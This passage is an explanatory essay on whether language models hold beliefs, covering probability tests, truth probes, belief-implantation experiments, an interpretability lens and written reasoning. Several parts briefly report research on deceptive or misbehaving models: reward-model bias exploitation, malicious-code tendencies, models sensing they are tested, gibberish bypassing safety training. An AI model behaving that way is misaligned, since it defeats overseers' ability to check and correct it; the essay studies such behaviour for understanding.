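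They could then predict the bets by fitting the formula to the thresholds and error costs, or predict the kidney decisions by fitting it to Werewolf and the experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly even when both the kind of instruction and the domain were new, and they accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they lost much of their accuracy.

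This is the best evidence in the study, because we would not expect a mere summary of the old answers to predict new ones. Smolin and Wilder also tried making the formulas more flexible, using curves with bends or two hidden numbers instead of one, but neither change made the predictions noticeably better.

If the model had both a belief about kidneys and an impression of general ill health, a second hidden number might have revealed the impression, provided the two had separate effects. But one number would still fit the model's answers if they followed general ill health alone, because all sixteen medical prompts concern kidney disease. The prediction across domains doesn't resolve this, because it tests how z affects decisions and not what z is about. A few prompts about an unrelated illness would supply the discriminant evidence.

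For the best models, one question may be enough to find out a model's belief about a patient, rather than sixteen. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the model's stated probability alone with predictions from all its other answers. In the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance, but it did worse in weak models. Inferring the belief from the other answers has therefore not yet corrected much in the strongest models, but it would be unwise to take the stated probability as the belief in the others.

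### When the same question gets different answers

A model may state a high probability and still turn down a good bet, as in the example of the one-dollar tickets. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the model lacks a coherent belief or just avoids gambling.

Smolin and Wilder used the fitted formulas to find the value of z at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. For weaker models, this value changed depending on whether the instructions stated a threshold, gave penalties for errors or offered a bet, even when the three were equivalent. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that they still have degrees of belief, because they say yes more often as z rises under every framing, but may not hold those beliefs as probabilities.

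This reading could make the claim very hard to refute, because we can explain a good deal of inconsistency by adjusting the threshold separately for each framing. The test on new instructions doesn't allow that adjustment, and the weaker models did badly on it. Saying that one of those models "has a degree of belief" is a weaker claim than saying it of GPT-5.6 Terra, because it lets us predict much less about how the model will respond to an instruction we haven't tried.

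A model can also ignore a threshold for reasons unrelated to belief. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later study by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, who found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. Similarly, a doctor might correctly judge a patient's risk to be 5% and still order a scan, even though her hospital has told her to wait for 20%.

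### When a model's choices reveal more than its figures

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues don't assume that a model follows instructions or wants anything in particular. They ask the model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. Experiments on people can't do this, because stating a probability may change what a person then chooses.

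If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decisions, it should include all the information about the outcome that affects those decisions. A model might state a 30% probability of heart disease for every patient in a group, but diagnose only some of them with it. If 45% of the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions reflect information about the patients that the stated probability leaves out.

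Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed in this way. To see how much this mattered, they trained a separate program to predict the true diagnosis from the model's stated probability, then let it use the model's decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama but only 5% to 6% for the other three, where the range of uncertainty sometimes included no improvement. So the stated probabilities were incomplete but contained most of the relevant information.

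The other condition is that choices should shift as the stated probability rises. The models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide, and a model may well decline most often in the middle of the range. The test therefore gives each option a value between 0 and 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is not, and checks whether the average value of the model's choices rises from one band of probabilities to the next. Suppose ruling out is worth 0, declining 0.5 and diagnosing 1. A model that rules out 80% of patients and declines the rest scores 0.1, and one that declines 30% and diagnoses 70% scores 0.85. The researchers search for any values that make the averages rise, rather than fixing them in advance. They found a clear rise in nine of the sixteen combinations and a clear violation in one, Llama on fever. The remaining six were compatible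 with choices that stayed level or rose.

To make any of this testable, they had to exclude choosers that value an action for its own sake in certain patients. Otherwise, a chooser that liked diagnosing heart disease in people over 60 would look perfectly rational without having any belief about their hearts. Some such restriction is unavoidable, so the result depends partly on a decision about what to count as belief.

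Yamin and colleagues describe passing the tests as closer to failing to refute a model's stated belief than to proving that the model holds it. An agent that reported random numbers and made random choices would pass the first test, because its choices would reveal nothing about the patients. An agent that passed both tests would behave like some roughly rational chooser with the stated belief, but a capable agent that was deliberately misreporting might behave the same way.

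### Evidence that the beliefs do not add up

The results so far concern beliefs at a single moment. Beliefs should also change sensibly when evidence arrives, and here the findings are less favourable. The standard is Bayes' rule, which says how a probability should change. Suppose a model states that a patient has a 20% chance of an infection, and that a certain test is positive in 90% of infected people and 30% of others. After a positive result, it should state

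$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.3}=0.43$$

If it states 60%, its figures are inconsistent, whatever the truth about the patient.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced Bayesian or nearly Bayesian updates, while in others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. These rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than the exact Bayesian calculation did.

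Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In the example, the 90% and 30% might be poor estimates, so that a calculation based on them gives a poor answer, while the 60% might reflect many similar cases in the training text. It is then unclear which figures express the model's beliefs about the test. A single degree of belief in the infection could still predict the model's later answers and decisions, as in Smolin and Wilder's study, but nobody could reliably infer from the model's other statements how that belief would change.

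*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* also reports that models' judgments often break the rules of probability, in ways that people's judgments do too. Yamin and colleagues tested one of these rules with medical profiles. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30% risk and non-smokers 10%, it should give 20% to a patient from the group whose smoking status is not stated. The models' figures were usually much less consistent than those of a simple statistical program trained on the real data. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

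Smolin and Wilder reply that people are also inconsistent, and nobody denies that they have beliefs for that reason. That is a good reply to someone who demands perfect coherence, but it doesn't help a doctor predict how the model will respond to a new test result, because she can't assume that it will respond consistently or as a person would.

These failures may shrink as models improve, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently. Some failures may also come from the indicator used to infer the belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated during games with those that probes read from their activations. In the early rounds, the probes' probabilities followed Bayes' rule more closely than the stated ones.

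How to interpret a failed test depends on whether a paper defines "belief" as the thing it measures or infers a belief from that measurement. *BASIL* (2025) uses the word for the probabilities a model gives when asked, and explicitly does not assume that they correspond to a hidden state. If those probabilities break Bayes' rule, the model's beliefs in that sense are incoherent, but no inference about a hidden state has failed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) refers to "direct access to internal beliefs" but means the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. These are outputs of the model's calculation, so the method does not support reading "internal" as a claim about a state behind them.

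### Whose belief it is

In the sentence "The model believes that this patient is probably healthy", "the model" could mean the trained program, the program in one conversation, or a character it is playing. Wilder raises the possibility that a language model is like a platform that can run many agents, each with its own beliefs. If so, contradictions between two characters would not show that any agent is incoherent. But the program might also have beliefs of its own, apart from its characters' beliefs, and then some contradictions would be evidence that the program is incoherent.

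Smolin and Wilder used an experiment to measure part of this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write out their reasoning about 30 cases in each domain, without telling them to settle on a number. Each model wrote five passages per case, which differed by chance. Starting from each passage, the researchers then asked for a probability five separate times, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

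Which of the five passages an answer followed accounted for roughly half of the variance among answers about the same case. It should have made no difference if the belief belonged entirely to the trained program. If the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fixing the passage would halve the variance from 100 to 50 and so reduce the standard deviation to about 7.

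A further experiment used all sixteen prompts after each passage. Estimates of z from answers that followed one passage still usefully predicted answers that followed a different passage about the same case, so conversations with one model have a good deal in common. Estimates from answers that followed the same passage generally predicted better, sometimes much better. For a doctor, this means that the stated belief in one conversation is a reasonable guide to another, but two colleagues who give the same model the same notes may get noticeably different beliefs.

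*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that probabilities from separate conversations frequently broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. Within a single dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent.

In a dialogue, a model can use its earlier figures to work out later ones. If it has already written 50% and 30% for two of three outcomes, it can get 20% for the third by subtraction. Consistent figures therefore don't by themselves show that each conversation has its own coherent belief. Smolin and Wilder's design avoids this problem because each answer that branched off from a passage could draw on the passage but not on the other answers.

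### A real state or a summary

In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the psychologist Borsboom recalls a talk in which the speaker said that a latent variable causes its indicators. An audience member asked whether he meant that mental concepts can cause things. The speaker replied that mass obviously causes the reading on a balance, but the questioner doubted that too.

Borsboom distinguishes several ways to understand a term such as "intelligence". For a realist, it refers to something that exists independently of the tests and causes people's scores. For an operationalist, it means only the procedure for obtaining a score. On a third view, which he associates with Cronbach and Meehl, the term gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other concepts and need not refer to anything real.

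He argues that the usual kind of latent variable model makes sense only on the realist view. In such a model, the answers vary because the hidden variable varies, and an estimate of that variable can be mistaken. Neither would be true of a number that simply summarized the answers, as an index of social status might summarize income, education and occupation. A pay rise would raise a person's index, but a higher index would not cause a pay rise. A researcher also would not expect income, education and occupation to become unrelated among people with the same index, because one person could reach that index through high pay and little schooling, and another through the reverse.

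Smolin and Wilder's equations have the realist form, because the answers depend on z and are independent of each other once z is fixed. But someone can use the equations without accepting everything they literally imply. Successful prediction is enough for an interpretationist, but someone who thinks of z as a cause needs further evidence, because the predictions would be just as good if z were not a cause.

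Borsboom also points out that a variable can explain differences between people without describing any process inside one person. Similarly, in Smolin and Wilder's data, z explains why a model's answers about one patient differ from its answers about another. The sixteen answers about each patient came from separate runs that had only the program and the patient's profile in common, so no single state was present throughout and produced them all.

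That leaves two possibilities. Each run may form about the same estimate of the patient's risk and then use it to answer whatever the prompt asks. Or the model may handle stated probabilities, bets and screening decisions by separate routes that weigh age, blood pressure and diabetes similarly, because the training text gives those factors similar weight in all three. One number would predict all sixteen answers in either case.

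The two possibilities would predict different results if someone could change the model's estimate of the risk without changing the profile. If the runs form a common estimate, the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions should all change together. If the routes are separate, a change that affects the bets might not affect the stated probability. The branching experiment comes close to such a test, because chance determined which passage of reasoning a model wrote, and both the stated probabilities and the decisions depended on the passage. But the passage was also part of the input for every later answer. If it described the patient's risk as low, those words could have shifted all the answers in that direction, even if no hidden estimate connected them.

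## Reading a belief from a model's activations

To change a model's estimate of a patient's risk without changing the patient's notes, someone first has to find the estimate in the model's activations, usually with a probe.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher writes a few thousand statements and labels each one true or false. She runs them through the language model and saves the activations at one layer, usually those for the last word, because only these can reflect the whole statement. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

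$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. If there are two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b is 0, the sum is 2 and p is 0.88. A training program compares p with the label, adjusts the weights to bring p closer to the label, and repeats this over all the statements. The language model itself doesn't change. The trained weights define a direction among the activations, and a statement's score rises the further its activations lie along that direction.

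The probe is connected to truth only through the labels. If the researcher had labelled the statements by whether they mention an animal, the same steps would have produced an animal detector. If all her true statements happened to mention animals and none of her false ones did, she could get an animal detector and mistake it for a truth detector. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this with a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and may then call a cow on sand a camel.

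Researchers can also use a probe to define a mental term. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and defines the "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score rises most in a single step. The definition is clear, and "layer of steepest rise" could replace the term throughout the paper. Toxicity has a belief point in this sense, but we can't infer from it whether the model believes anything about toxicity.

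### A truth detector that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) developed an early and influential probe for truth in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Facebook and 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about one subject.

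Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and the probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50%. Probes that had scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored 37% to 41% on the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. They would have scored about 18% if negation had no effect on their outputs, so it had some effect.

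More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes scored 53% to 60% on the negated facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that adding more negated statements would probably produce a better probe. But many other properties coincide with truth in the training data, such as being both true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. A researcher can't separate all of these from truth, because she can only use statements she can label confidently, and those tend to be widely accepted and easy to check. She can't include contested claims, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, although these are the ones on which she would most like to know the model's opinion. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't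 Know?* (2025) proposes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than truth.

The labels also record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes. If a model has picked up a popular misconception, a perfect truth detector and a perfect belief detector would produce opposite results for it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with someone who forecasts stock prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's answers, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. A probe might likewise extract accurate information from activations that the model uses in some other way.

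### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth should be logically consistent, so they looked for a direction in the model's activations with that property.

They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They saved the activations for both. To remove the effect of the words themselves, they subtracted the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No". The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimized the average of

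$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for the models' tendency to favour one answer. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. If the probe had only been detecting the answer the model was about to give, its accuracy should have fallen too.

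Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to have the required consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of the questions has it. Take any such property, for example whether the question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

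$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0$$

A perfect loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training produces them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

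In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave an opinion of hers that the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is a failure of the method even if her opinion stood out because the prompt practically tells the model to agree with her, since Burns and colleagues wanted to separate what a model knows from what it has reason to write.

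Levinstein and Herrmann had found a similar failure with plain sentences and their negations. Their probes had a loss close to zero but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the probe's average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although about half of each kind were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to remove that signal.

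They also pointed out that this method could not measure degrees of belief even if it did find truth. The loss is lower for probe outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 than for 0.6 and 0.4, so training pushes the probe toward certainty no matter how unsure the model is.

### Four requirements

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein asked what else a pattern of activations must do to count as belief-like. They proposed four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

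The first is accuracy. On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the probe should mostly find true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but we would assume nothing about her views on monetary policy. We test a probe's accuracy by comparing its output with labelled statements. A probe can pass by tracking something that merely coincides with truth, as the experiments with negation showed.

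Coherence requires the probe to give compatible scores to a statement and its negation, and similar scores to two wordings of the same statement. The probe must also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should still add up to one. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could also pass the negation part of this test, for example by giving a statement 0.7 and the alternative, "false or not commonly believed", 0.3.

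A probe meets the third requirement, uniformity, if it works across subjects. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about numbers. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. They accept that a model that keeps track of truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them all with one probe. A probe's failure to work across subjects therefore doesn't show that the model has no beliefs. A probe that does work across subjects may still be tracking a property other than truth, such as whether a statement is widely accepted.

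The last requirement, use, is that the model must rely on the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes in the right way. The right change is hard to specify in general because it depends on the model's other states. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

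These requirements, like the roles in Lewis's definitions, partly reflect a choice about how to use the word "belief", but whether anything in a particular model meets them is a question of fact. Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four. They trained probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer, and on the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did, and probes trained on varied data found consistent directions across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

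This improves on the early probes because the same study provides evidence of both accuracy and use. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. The moderate coherence is the main concern for anyone who wants to use a probe, because the early probes failed on negations. A hospital that wanted to use such a probe to check whether a model believes a patient is healthy would first need to know how often the probe also gives a high score to "The patient is not healthy".

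### Changing the activations

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and measure how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a statement, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". They then shifted the activations from the "true" side of the supposed truth direction to the "false" side, or the other way, and measured the probabilities again. If the model systematically does worse after such changes, that is evidence that it was using the direction.

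A shift of this kind might only make the model more likely to write the word "False". To check, a researcher could push the activations for "Canberra is the capital" towards falsity and then ask, "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" The model should answer yes if the push changed something like a belief, and no if it only favoured negative answers. She should also push the activations equally far in a random direction, since any large disturbance may make a model perform badly.

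An even better test uses a task that doesn't ask about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now chooses the newspaper because it offers some protection, a general tendency to say no would not explain the choice, and the model has combined the altered representation with the goal of staying dry.

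*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) reports an intervention of this kind on real models. The study looked at when models take back a wrong answer they have just given. They did so only when their internal state indicated that they "believed" the answer was wrong, and changing that state changed whether they took it back. Models made to treat their answer as wrong were also more likely to try to check it.

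The "belief" measured in that study often disagreed with what the model appeared to know when the researchers asked it separate factual questions. If we call the first "belief" and the second "knowledge", as Yang does, a model can know the right answer but not believe that its own answer is wrong. The two terms refer to different measurements here, though the description would sound odd for a person. The intervention shows that the measured "belief" affects retraction, but not whether it is what the model "really" believes, and a critic could reasonably call it doubt about the answer instead.

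### Planting something to find

If researchers can put a model in a known state, they can test a probe on it, much as chemists test a new instrument on a sample whose contents they already know.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave language models long sequences of symbols from 40 simple random processes. Each process switches between hidden states and produces a symbol at every step. Someone who knows the rules can calculate, from the symbols so far, the exact probability that the process is in each hidden state. The paper calls this set of probabilities the "belief state" and uses it as the known state. Unlike a model's opinion about kidneys, it has a correct value at every step.

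The researchers then tried to predict the belief state from the activations. For each sequence, they trained a probe on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others, all after the first 15,000 symbols. The alternative was that the activations contained only the probabilities for the next symbol, which a language model has to calculate anyway. Suppose a process prints 0 next in either of two hidden states, but then prints 1 if it was in the first state and 0 if it was in the second. The probabilities for the next symbol are the same in both states, so if a probe can tell the states apart, the activations must contain more than those probabilities.

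Across the 40 processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than next-symbol predictions and other controls did, and the difference followed the theory's predictions. The probes found no extra information where the theory predicted none, which is a good reason to trust such probes when they do find something. But the researchers trained a new probe for each sequence, so the result doesn't show whether one probe could read the belief state in all of them. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

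Nobody can calculate what a model ought to believe about ordinary facts, but researchers can train it on something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the right temperature is 350°F). For each claim, another language model wrote documents such as news articles and textbook pages from an imaginary world where the claim was true. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in the model's instructions and editing its parameters directly.

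To measure how deeply a model believed each claim, they defined "belief depth" by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it holds on to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent genuine knowledge. To test whether the model used a claim, they asked it to write a program for a smart oven or estimate how much a bakery spends on maintenance. To challenge the model, they told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

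Directly edited models did badly on all the tests. Models given the claim in their instructions used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged, and their activations represented it differently from genuine knowledge. Models trained on the documents used most of the claims, defended them, and often represented them much as they represented genuine facts. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticize a text that made the claim.

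These experiments separate properties that coincide in ordinary data. A probe that tracked truth, or what most people believe, should reject the claim about cakes however the researchers trained the model. But training on the documents often made the activations resemble those for genuine knowledge, so the probes were responding to something about the model itself, as a measure of belief should. The early experiments could not show this.

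The probe might still be detecting familiar text rather than belief, because the training documents stated each false claim thousands of times. The result for gravity counts somewhat against this, because the model read just as many documents about the inverse cube law. However, its original training must have contained far more text contradicting that law than contradicting the claim about cakes, so familiarity could explain part of the difference.

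Slocum and colleagues infer from activations that the models given false claims in their instructions "know" the claims are false. Those models also gave up the claims under pressure, which supports this inference. But a probe that detected only what a model had learned in training, and missed anything it learned from the prompt, would give the same result. One could test for this by putting a new, true fact in the instructions, such as that today's meeting has moved to room 12. If the probe also classifies this as false, it can't show that the model doubts its instructions.

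Belief depth as a whole can't serve as an independent check on the probe, because it includes the probe's result as one of its three parts. To validate the probe, researchers should compare its result with the other two parts. Those two parts can disagree, as they did for gravity, and a single figure for "depth" would then hide what the model does.

### The case of the "global workspace"

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported on a different way of reading activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did not choose labels and train a probe to predict them. They measured how changes in the activations at one layer affect what the model is likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

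$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The fraction measures how much a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and word position t changes the activations at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The 𝔼 means an average over positions and a thousand prompts. The researchers apply this average effect to a particular set of activations to get a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model write. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

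When asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five. But the lens also listed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. It listed "halfway" because, on average over many contexts, these activations make the model more likely to write that word at some point. To say that the model was thinking about being halfway is an interpretation of that measurement.

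Gurnee and colleagues call a set of representations "workspace-like" if it has five properties: the model can report them, call them up when instructed, reason with them and apply them flexibly to different tasks, and they make up only a small part of what it processes. The first property was built into the search, since the lens finds representations that the model can put into words. The other four could have been absent. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. This finding is about what the representations do, and it would be just as important if the paper had given them a different name.

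The lens was also tested on models whose tendencies were already known. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one with a tendency to write malicious code. So the lens can pick up signs of a planted tendency. To know how far to trust it on an unfamiliar model, we would also need to know how often these words appear when a model has no such tendency.

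The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialized processes work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found this whole architecture in a language model. The model has no obviously separate processors for its input, and it passes information forward through its layers, whereas the brain sends it around in loops. It is also unclear whether representations compete to enter the model's workspace as sharply as they do in the brain according to the theory. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

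Their definition of "workspace-like" therefore leaves out much of what the title suggests to someone who knows the theory. Such a reader is likely to ask the question that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) use as their title, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The two neuroscientists helped to develop the theory, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Concluding that a model is conscious because it has the five properties requires the further premise that anything with those properties is conscious, which no measurement with the lens can establish.

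The name did suggest a useful experiment. If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses to report, then training it to say different things about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations mostly reversed the improvement. This supports the claim that reporting and reasoning share representations, but not the parts of the brain theory that the researchers left out, because the prediction didn't depend on them.

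A more basic problem with using the lens to identify beliefs is that it mostly reads single words, and a belief needs something closer to a sentence. During some safety tests, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it had not before. Gurnee and colleagues take the words to mean that the model recognized it was being tested. Removing the representations shows that they affected the model's behaviour, but "fake" could be part of "this situation is fake", "this email might be fake" or "I should not send anything fake". A researcher could distinguish these by making only the email look suspicious in one test and only the whole scenario in another, then checking when the word appears and what changes when she removes it.

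## Deciding whether the written reasoning is the thinking

Finding a word such as "fake" in a model's activations doesn't show what the model takes to be fake. Many models also write whole sentences about a problem before they answer it, and those sentences can look like the model's thoughts.

Suppose someone asks a model which day comes 100 days after a Tuesday. It writes, "100 is 14 × 7 plus 2, so I count two days on from Tuesday," and answers "Thursday". An observer who says "the model is thinking" could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

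| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| People call this text "thinking" | A stated definition, or a record of how people use the word | The screen shows "Thinking" above the text |
| Writing the text improves the answer | The model's accuracy with and without the text | It gets the day right more often when it writes first |
| The content of the text leads to the answer | A change to the content that changes the answer to match | If someone changes "plus 2" to "plus 3" and "two days" to "three", it answers "Friday" |
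| The text reports how the model reached the answer | Evidence about the process from a source other than the text | It did divide by seven, and wasn't following a guess by the user |

Written reasoning can improve a model's answers even if its content doesn't matter, because each extra token gives the model another round of calculation. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler produced some of the same gains.

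The content of the written steps can also lead to the answer without showing where the answer came from. If the user had added, "I think it's Thursday," the model might have written whatever steps end in Thursday. Editing those steps might still change the answer to Friday, even though they would not mention the user's guess. Conversely, a model could find the answer while it processes the question and then write an accurate account of how it did so, in which case deleting the account would not change the answer.

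OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, describes the company's models as "trained to think before they answer" and says they can produce a long chain of thought first. If "think" is just a name for producing that text, using the word is a matter of definition and needs no experiment. OpenAI also says that the models learn to recognize their mistakes, which does need to be tested by experiment.

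Kambhampati and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the text their models produce before answering. Some chat programs display a summary instead, which is a different text and can't have led to the answer.

### The case against the label

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text improves answers, but object that nobody has shown that its content leads to the solution by steps a person could check. They claim only that the text need not have a readable meaning, not that it never has one. Developers usually reward a model in training only for its final answer, so training doesn't directly make the steps correct.

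DeepSeek's R1 writes pages of unstructured prose, which is hard to check, so the group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the A* algorithm's search through it, and the path A* found. Given a new maze, a trained model wrote its own record and then a path, and a program checked whether the record was a valid search that led to that path. Valid records and correct paths were only loosely correlated, especially for mazes unlike those in training.

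The researchers then trained models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found the right path about as often as models trained on correct records, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the models trained on swapped records more accurate, but the records they produced were still rarely valid.

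Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model may improve because its training data has a consistent pattern, whatever that pattern means. More speculatively, they suggest that the written reasoning works like an addition to the prompt that happens to make the right answer more likely. Such an addition need not make sense to a reader. Strings of gibberish, for example, can bypass a model's safety training.

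The maze results show that better answers are not evidence that the content of the text produced them, but they leave open whether content sometimes does. In the swapped training data, the record never helped to find the path, so the models could only learn to do without it. R1 began as a large model trained on human writing, and rewarding it for right answers favours any text that helps, including text that helps because of its content. Results from small maze models may therefore not apply well to R1.

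The group's experiments with existing Llama and Qwen models are closer to R1. Models trained on examples with wrong steps and right answers gave better answers than models trained on examples where both were right. But the examples with wrong steps also taught the models to give answers that didn't follow from the steps.

The researchers also tested whether the length of the written record reflects the difficulty of the problem. They gave a model trained on complicated mazes a "maze" with no walls, which A* would solve with very little searching. The model often wrote an extremely long record, sometimes until it reached its length limit, and failed to find the path. Length had appeared to track difficulty on mazes like those in its training, so a researcher who tested only those could easily have concluded that length measures how much work a problem needs.

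DeepSeek's developers reported that R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly realized something, and counted this among the most impressive things they observed. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change in her internal state, but that the model has no such state. In their view, the only difference when the model calculates the next token is that the text now includes "aha".

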